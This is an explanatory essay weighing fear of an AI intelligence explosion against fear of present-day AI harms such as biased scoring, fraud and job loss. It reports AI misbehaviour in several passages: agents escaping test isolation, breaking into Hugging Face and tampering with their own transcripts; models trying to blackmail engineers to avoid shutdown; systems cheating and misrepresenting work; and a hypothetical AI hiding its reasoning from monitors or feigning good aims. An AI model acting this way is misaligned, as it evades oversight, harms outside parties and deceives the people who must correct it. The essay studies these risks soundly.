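# Fear of an Intelligence Explosion and Fear of Present-Day AI Systems

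## What each fear is about

Fear of artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. Some people fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress speeds up sharply, and humans can no longer control what follows. Others fear the systems that companies already sell, run or test, because those systems do harm now. These systems include chatbots, programs that score job or loan applicants, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The two fears have separate histories and mostly separate literatures.

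### The intelligence explosion and the words around it

Worry about machines surpassing humans is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip human powers, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Fourteen years later, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the mechanism that most later writers still use. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points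 out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on repetition, in which a first AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at the kind of research that produced it.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so fear was not his main motive for writing it. He expected the machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

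In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the prospect more darkly and gave it its lasting name. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, it would create still greater intelligence in still less time, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He called this a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point, and nobody before it could foresee what would come after. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, though Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind.

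Vinge thought the singularity could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain, so it could arrive without any program building its successor. He listed the automation of increasingly high-level jobs as a sign that the singularity was near, while critics of present-day systems consider that automation a harm in itself.

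People now commonly use "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts them in causal order, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the supposed end state.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. Some writers define it more strictly than others. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Zhang and colleagues, following a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguish a weak form, in which a system improves its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, from a strong form, in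 which it improves its capacity to improve. They know of no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, so recursive self-improvement has plainly begun by Ord's definition, though not by the stricter one. The claim that self-improvement "has started" is therefore weak evidence on its own that an explosion is near.

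An intelligence explosion is a possible sharp acceleration in AI progress, with years of progress happening in months or less. In the route Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes on a growing share of research tasks until it drives the whole process, and capabilities then expand very fast if no lasting bottleneck appears. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the idea to technology in general and argues that advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of development in less than a decade.

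"Singularity" has a narrower meaning in mathematics, that of a quantity growing without limit in finite time. Ord uses the word in this sense and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable, since something would stop the process first.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the classes:

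- slow takeoff: decades or centuries;
- moderate takeoff: months or years;
- fast takeoff: minutes to days.

Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. The guide's author found his case weak.

Other writers divide the scale differently. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a "hard" takeoff of minutes, hours or days with a "soft" one of perhaps many months or years. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff may last months, weeks or days. A ten-month takeoff would thus be fast for them, moderate for Bostrom and soft for Sarma, so a stated duration is more reliable than a label. A fast takeoff also doesn't have to be an intelligence explosion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) allows for one that is quick but continuous with earlier trends, leaves no single group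 far ahead, and has some cause other than AI improving AI.

Several measures of pace recur in the debate. Generation time is the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build, and step size is how much more capable each generation is than the last. Doubling time is how long a chosen measure of capability takes to double. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

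Researchers disagree about how likely an explosion is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that since 2016 a majority of survey respondents have seen at least an "about even chance" that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming humans at every task. The typical respondent gave a 20% probability of explosive progress within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years. These are opinions about a hypothetical future, and they depend on how the question is worded. In July 2025, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society met at the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report. Their views on the likelihood also diverged widely, but they broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

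### Present-day systems

Fear of present-day systems covers more varied harms. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists bias and its effect on social justice, misinformation from deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video), loss of privacy, disputes over intellectual property, and AI's energy use. The fear also covers fraud, surveillance and job loss.

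None of these harms requires a machine with aims of its own. A program that ranks job applicants can reproduce the prejudice in old hiring records. A scammer can use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, and an employer can use it to monitor far more people than its managers could. In the last two cases, the software may work as its makers intended, and the harm comes from how someone chose to use it.

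Since 2026 the fear of present-day AI has also covered agents that act outside their permission, after agents under test at leading companies broke into other organisations' computers. Safety researchers had long discussed such behaviour as a danger of much stronger AI, so these cases belong to both debates. A person who worries mainly about the future may treat such a case as a warning sign, in which a weaker system does bearable harm and shows how a stronger one could fail, while the owner of the computers is simply dealing with a break-in.

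### AI ethics and AI safety

The two fears correspond loosely to two research communities. AI ethics deals mostly with the social harms of current technology, while AI safety deals mostly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. This includes the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which researchers call existential risk. Häggström describes the difference as one of emphasis, with considerable overlap. He would drop the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

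Even so, relations between the two communities are poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, joked in 2022 that they "despise each other". They quarrel mainly over attention. Many AI ethicists hold that talk of extinction draws interest and money away from people whom AI is already hurting, and Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known ethicists, has dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story". Häggström found far fewer complaints from the safety side about the ethicists, but he places himself mostly on the safety side, so his count deserves some caution.

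Häggström cites two preliminary studies of whether one concern crowds out the other. Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of attention to AI ethics after two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI appeared that spring, and found a substantial net increase over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who first encountered safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive, and the release of GPT-4 that same spring could have raised interest in every question about AI at once. Still, the evidence so far doesn't support the confident claim that attention to one field reduces attention to the other.

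### The two fears compared

The table compares the fears. "Loss of control" means that humans can no longer stop, correct or redirect an AI system.

| | Intelligence explosion | Present-day systems |
|---|---|---|
| What people fear | Loss of control to AI far more capable than any human | Biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, lost work; agents that act outside their permission |
| How the harm arises | AI does more and more of AI research, progress compounds, and human oversight falls behind | People misuse the systems or rely on them carelessly; agents have wide access and little supervision |
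| What evidence exists | Indirect: growing use of AI in AI research, mathematical models, expert opinion | Direct: recorded cases and measured effects, though the share due to AI is often in dispute |
| Who suffers | Possibly everyone, including later generations | Particular people first, such as rejected applicants, fraud victims, displaced workers and owners of attacked computers |
| How long it takes | Minutes to years after AI reaches roughly human level, if takeoff is fast or moderate | Seconds for a fraudulent payment, years for a change in the job market; much of it is under way |
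| Whether people can undo it | Perhaps never, once control has gone | Often, at least in part; leaked private data stays leaked |

There is better evidence for the harms of present-day AI systems, but the loss feared from an intelligence explosion is larger and harder to repair. Two people can accept every entry in the table and still rank the fears differently because they give different weight to a harm that nobody has yet observed.

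A person can also hold both fears. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has said that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that they "need to be confronted urgently". Whittaker's remark fits someone who fears only present-day AI. Someone else might fear only an intelligence explosion, because they expect one and trust courts and regulators to cope with today's harms. A person who regards AI in research as one more tool, like the spreadsheet, and finds current harms tolerable may hold neither fear.

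Fear of a very capable AI does not require an explosion. The basic argument, as Häggström sets it out, is that machines vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking control are possible, that developers could build them in the not-too-distant future, and that such machines may pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless developers take great care. This argument still holds if progress is steady, though the machines would arrive later. An explosion also does not have to end badly. Sarma even argues that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if its designers had built the first systems correctly. That is a big assumption, and if it proves false, people may still have a chance to intervene in a soft takeoff.

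### Time to repair

Speed matters because mistakes take time to repair. Correction time runs from the start of a mistake until people have noticed it, understood it and put a repair into force. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives an easy case, in which a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In its hard case, a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, so shutting down the original no longer solves the problem.

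Institutions can be slow to act even after they notice a problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, even though everyone involved knew the matter was urgent. The delay was possibly because the US regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that annual assessments of AI will be too slow to guide decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

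Optimists and pessimists both argue from how much time people would have to respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which collects arguments from debates about AI risk, includes the claim that self-improving AI would need huge computing facilities that take years to build, giving society time to observe, debate and respond. Toner and colleagues warn that faster progress leaves people less time to notice, understand and intervene. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones. Both fears therefore depend heavily on how long people have to repair a mistake after noticing it.

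## The case for fearing an intelligence explosion most

People who fear an intelligence explosion more than any other AI risk think nobody would have time to correct one kind of mistake. Many of them accept what critics say about biased software, fraud and lost jobs, but they rank those harms lower because a society that suffers them can still notice them, argue about them and change course. An AI system strong enough to take control could make that impossible.

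### The argument in four premises

1. AI systems come to do most or all of the research that improves AI.
2. The gains compound, because each generation of systems does that research better and faster than the last.
3. The systems that come out of this process exceed human power to oversee them.
4. When a system of that strength fails, people cannot repair the failure, because the system can stop them.

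If all four premises hold, humanity could permanently lose control through a mistake it gets no chance to learn from. People can hold this view without thinking that outcome likely. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Measured in expected deaths, a risk that high outweighs any harm AI does today. But the figure is one man's judgement, and nobody can test it. The four premises also describe only how bad a failure would be. Concluding that failure is likely requires the further assumption that developers may well fail to give such a system the aims they intended.

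Each premise has its own opponents. Some people deny that AI is starting to do AI research in any new sense. They liken today's AI tools to the modern programming languages that spared programmers from writing machine code, a view Toner and colleagues describe without endorsing. Others accept that AI can automate AI research but deny that the gains compound, because experiments need scarce computing power and good ideas get harder to find. People also dispute whether AI can help humans supervise AI and whether anyone can slow progress, both of which affect whether the new systems would exceed human oversight. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued against the claim that a failure would be beyond repair, because he expects people to have practised on weaker systems first.

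The evidence is strongest for the claim about automation and weaker for the claims that follow. The think tank IFP examined a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the means to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but considered the resulting acceleration and the risks less well understood.

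Two groups of critics need not dispute the premises. People who prioritise present-day systems object to the ranking because it lets a loss that nobody has observed outweigh losses that are already happening. People who worry about slow change agree that some failures are irreversible but deny that only an explosion could cause one. The economics writer Noah Smith is also sceptical of the emphasis, and complains in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on this one event.

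### The 22-author paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers set out the fear at length in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

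They define an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress". This definition concerns only pace, so it doesn't require that the process end in a godlike machine or that humans stop contributing to the research.

The paper mostly concerns an explosion driven by software, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research processes. New chips and data centres take years to build, but a company can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost at once. This weakens the reassuring argument that self-improving AI would have to wait for new computing facilities, although experiments still need computing power.

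Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism as growth in a workforce. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems match human experts and cost about as much to run as today's, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, or more. Those systems would then help build more efficient successors, so the same computers could run more of them. With full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If nothing else got in the way, they estimate, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

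To show that the number of researchers matters, the paper imagines the reverse case, in which today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower and progress slowed dramatically. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because a company that lost nine in ten of its researchers would have to drop valuable work, whereas extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, as the paper acknowledges.

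Their evidence that the process has begun comes largely from the companies. Anthropic reports that in March 2026 its AI systems completed 1% of its R&D work with people supervising only at a high level, and that the share was 26% by August. But the authors also say that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. They add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

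Chan and colleagues see three ways in which an explosion would add to the risks of advanced AI. Dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, society would have less time to steer away from them or adapt, and defences could fall behind even if AI sped them up too. In computer security, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine.

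Humans could also lose oversight and control. If AI systems do the research, a system with harmful aims could build those aims into its successors or escape its containment. In one real case, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They then tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions.

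The remaining risk is that an intelligence explosion could give some people unchecked power, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Courts, rival companies and other states can restrain an actor only if it can't vastly outthink and outperform them. An explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first.

The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) summed up one of the paper's main claims by saying that people would have less time and less knowledge to notice and correct problems. They would have less time because progress would be faster. They could lose knowledge because automation would reduce their part in AI research, and with it "the opportunities and expertise" they need to find and fix faults. An engineer who no longer writes training code or reads the results of experiments is less likely to recognise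 an odd result, and in an explosion would also have only weeks to look into it. Expertise could also fade at a steady pace of progress, so this part of the argument holds even without an explosion.

The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. According to the paper, productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Limits on data and computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs of three months or more could all slow progress. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research.

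They make three requests of governments, and want the preparations finished beforehand because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking:

- Find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments would require standard reports on how much AI research AI systems do, how fast capabilities rise and what goes wrong, and could place independent auditors inside some companies.
- Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety conditions for further development, the means to pause particular work in data centres, and what GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, calls a speed limit on capabilities growth.
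- Prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans, better medical defences against AI-assisted biological attack, and safeguards on governments' own use of AI.

The authors warn that badly made rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, finds such warnings from AI companies strange, Exame reports, because nobody is building more computing capacity than the people who ask others to slow them down. Huang sells the chips for that capacity, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the inconsistency is real. Pachocki, for one, is taking part in the race he warns about. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, yet he calls racing ahead "at all costs" absurd.

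Companies can sincerely fear an intelligence explosion and still race. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports one explanation from a safety event in October 2026, which compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each party does better by going ahead. Some people at the event rejected the comparison. In any case, Huang's objection is about the companies' motives and does not refute any of the four premises.

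### The first try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-known reason for thinking that a failure could be final. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their methods only before any AI system is able to take over, when a failure does limited damage and they can try again. The methods must then work on a system that could defeat everyone if it chose to, and if they fail, nobody will be left in a position to improve them.

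The book compares building AI to building space probes. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but it has to work in space, where nobody can reach it to fix a broken part. AI developers are in a worse position, according to the book, because space engineers understand the machine they have built. Developers grow an AI system through training and know little about how it works inside.

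Their takeover story includes a safety method that works on weak systems but fails on strong ones. Developers can screen an AI system's reasoning for dangerous thoughts as long as it reasons in words people understand. In the story, Conitzer explains, the system's thinking drifts into something like a different language, with different concepts as well as different words, and so gets past guardrails meant to catch bad thoughts. The method had passed its earlier tests, but only on systems that still thought in familiar terms.

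The first-try argument applies however slowly AI improves, as long as some system is eventually the first that could take over. An intelligence explosion makes the problem worse because it leaves developers less time with the systems just below that level.

Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already changing the world. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. People would therefore live and work with many intermediate systems, and could practise on them, before any system could take over.

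In 2022 he answered an essay by Yudkowsky called *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that developers have to get alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand. For example, researchers can deliberately train a small model to deceive them and then see which methods catch it. He conceded that nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before building the next system, so a company could ignore the results of such experiments and go ahead. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

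Yudkowsky answers that some failures may first appear in systems that are already dangerous. A system that has no chance of taking over has little reason to try. One that wants to take over, but expects people to catch it, has a reason to behave well until its chances improve. It would look the same in a test as a system with good aims. A long run of well-behaved intermediate systems would then be little evidence of how the first system able to take over would behave.

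The disagreement is about how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. The Hugging Face case supports both sides. The agents were far from able to take over the world, yet they broke out of their limits and coordinated without permission. This supports Christiano, because it shows that some important failures appear early enough to study. But the agents also tried to alter the record of what they had done, and that kind of behaviour makes practice on weak systems misleading.

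Practice also takes time. If the gap between generations shrinks to weeks, people will hardly have begun to study the intermediate systems before newer ones replace them. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems do the alignment research, so that it speeds up along with everything else. Conitzer doubts that this removes the problem. If humans hand the research over completely, their last piece of alignment work is building the AI that does it, and they still get only one try at giving that system the right aims. He thinks full automation would be better than nothing but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He does favour getting some help from AI.

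Christiano himself has become more alarmed. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor reports. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he says that AI capabilities advanced very rapidly over the past year and that alignment remains a difficult technical problem. He also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). His warnings don't mean that practice is useless, but they fit his 2022 concession that companies may go ahead without doing enough of it.

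### Calm about today's models

People who hold this view can be surprisingly calm about AI break-ins when people are still able to respond. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure, but outside investigators could still examine what the agents had done, and OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

By the same reasoning, many small failures can be good news to someone who mainly fears an explosion, because they serve as warnings while doing bearable harm, if developers learn from them. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused any real-world harm.

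People can be calm about the damage AI does today and still be alarmed about where the technology is heading. In July 2025 Hinton compared current AI systems to a "cute tiger cub", which is dangerous mainly because of what it will become. In the same interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he also expressed concern about behaviour that models already showed, such as attempts to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Calm about today's systems would also stop being reasonable if one began to survive outside its operators' computers.

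A weakness of this attitude is that the person harmed often can't respond, even if society as a whole still can. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a program made the decision, and a fraud victim may never get the money back.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

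Their reasons resemble those in the 22-author paper. In 18 interviews, researchers described automated AI research as a "meta risk" that makes all other risks worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to use systems that can do AI research only internally, which would leave outsiders with less information.

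Researchers can name a risk as severe without expecting it to happen. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have both named the risk and voiced such doubts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually sustains itself without humans. This is a stronger claim than Chan and colleagues make, so a researcher could reject it and still expect years of progress to fit into months.

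Company and academic researchers differed most over how hard automation would be. Most company researchers saw a clear path through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual and visible.

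The two groups also work in different surroundings. Everyone interviewed at the companies reported regular discussions of self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. The academics had often given it little thought, and one interviewee said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers see new systems first and have watched predictions of failure turn out wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, but their profession rewards criticism, so neither group's confidence settles who is right.

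The count of 20 out of 25 is also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, and it is less informative than the reasons the researchers gave. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been the ones who already took the subject seriously. Of the 25 interviewed, seven were found through searches for papers on topics such as self-improvement and intelligence explosions, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviewers did look for people who disagreed with them, and they don't claim to have found a consensus in the field.

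The researchers disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some feared that a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Almost all favoured more openness about what the companies are doing, which is also the first thing Chan and colleagues ask of governments.

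## The case for putting present-day systems first

People who put present-day systems first point to harm that has already happened to people they can name. Investigators can often trace the harm to a particular decision, and often know how to prevent a repeat. An intelligence explosion depends on a series of steps that nobody has yet seen happen from beginning to end. Governments, researchers and donors can't deal with everything at once, so people who hold this view would put most of the effort where it is sure to help someone.

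Doubt about an intelligence explosion isn't enough to justify putting present-day systems first. Suppose each of the four premises behind the fear of an explosion has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, and developers then have a 50% chance of giving the resulting system the wrong aims. The chance of disaster is still about 3%, which is a lot if the disaster is permanent. The case also depends on present harms being serious, remedies being achievable, and the two causes competing for the same money and attention.

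### Harm on record

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, which pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan (2023) explain in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the accusations rested on risk profiles created with AI systems. The administration had replaced human judgement with software to be more efficient, so there was less to stop it from demanding money on the basis of a mistaken profile.

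Brauner and Chan also describe a health-care program meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Because of institutional racism, less money had historically gone to Black patients, so a Black patient could look less needy than an equally sick white one. The program therefore discriminated against Black patients, though nobody had intended it to.

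In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another medical example. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could rely partly on a diagnosis that a doctor had made. That information was missing when the tool had to predict sepsis before anyone had spotted it.

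These failures have ordinary causes and ordinary remedies. Designers could have had the system predict illness instead of spending, and an official could have reviewed each accusation before a family received a demand. Such remedies are easier to identify in hindsight, though. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that errors like the one with the antibiotics are hard to catch in complex models, and that auditing methods aren't yet good enough.

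Present-day harm can also come from old technology. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Pausing development of the most advanced AI would not help the people this software misjudges.

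Newer systems also cause documented problems. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy and research organisation, studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and a national election in Switzerland. It found that the chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*).

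The evidence is weaker for some other harms on the usual list. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts AI risks into observable and speculative ones, and lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable ones. But these are jobs that AI might affect, so the figure is a forecast, not a count of people who have lost work. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made the narrower claim that a small number of occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had seen substantial losses. The present-day list therefore includes both observed and predicted harms, so that distinction does not neatly separate it from an intelligence explosion.

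### How much of the larger risk they deny

El Louadi comes closest to denying the larger risk. He finds no recorded case of sustained self-improvement, of an AI system with strategic awareness of its own, or of misaligned aims that standard methods can't handle. He argues that this absence, sixty years after Good's paper, should make people more sceptical. Yet for most of those sixty years no machine could do any AI research, so the lack of self-improvement then was little evidence against it happening later.

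He also points out that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. Gains on any test with a maximum score must shrink as models approach it, so the decline is poor evidence that progress is slowing. He released the paper in November 2025, while it was still under review. The agents that tampered with records of their own actions in 2026 make it harder to share his confidence about strategic behaviour.

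In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues accept that extinction through AI is possible but consider it extremely unlikely. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips, raw materials and repairs. A superintelligent system would presumably know this and want to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, with mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories that ran themselves. Building that economy would take many large steps, and people could stop at each of them. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would also take many steps at which people could stop, and the four consider it dangerous even with quite stupid AI.

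Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that such checkpoints exist but trust only those that come before anyone builds a superintelligence. Afterwards, they argue, the system could make money on financial markets or persuade people to supply what it needed. Richards and colleagues anticipated the point about persuasion and answer that society should train people and develop software to resist AI manipulation now, much as it does with phishing emails. Such training and software would be useful whatever happens later, but they would protect people from a superintelligence only if its methods resembled those of today's scammers. A checkpoint also works only if somebody is willing to stop there, and a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to do so.

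Richards and colleagues also compare human extinction from AI to an asteroid strike. People know a strike could happen but spend little to prevent it because it is improbable. Astronomers have physical evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the comparison assumes the low probability that is in dispute.

Others accept that the danger is real but rank it below other harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, says that developers must eventually face the threat and that building superintelligence before anyone makes progress on alignment would be extremely risky. It puts other harms first on the grounds that this danger is far off. In July 2025, it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Anthropic's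 count of 26% for August 2026 has since undercut that claim, as even a much lower share would have. By the commentary's own reasoning, the danger has therefore become more urgent.

AlgorithmWatch's position depends little on timing, so such surprises affect it less. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people weigh them. They mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a figure that outweighs every wrong done to anyone alive. Loi and colleagues consider this false precision, because the 1%, unlike the odds of a coin toss, is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. They also argue that human rights don't belong in such a calculation, since a large enough benefit to somebody else would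 then justify violating them.

This is a good reply to longtermists, but many people who fear an intelligence explosion have arguments that don't depend on the far future. Hinton's 10% is his estimate of the chance of an extinction that would kill people alive today. A government that refuses to multiply uncertain numbers also still has to divide its budget, and it will rank the risks somehow, if only by habit.

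Loi and colleagues also argue from the longtermists' own concern for survival. Violations of human rights can erode democracy, a weaker democracy is worse at coordinating, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. If that is right, people who care only about survival should also care about the Dutch families. They call this path to catastrophe about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but concede that the broader claim, that longtermists underrate such dangers, needs empirical research.

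### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends less on ranking harms than on how technology spreads. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan also told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people do research on them. He expects the big changes to take decades because so much has to go right before a capable model can change the economy.

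"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Different factors limit the speed of each. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but a hospital or a bank must find out where a product fails before relying on it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because their mistakes on public roads can kill people.

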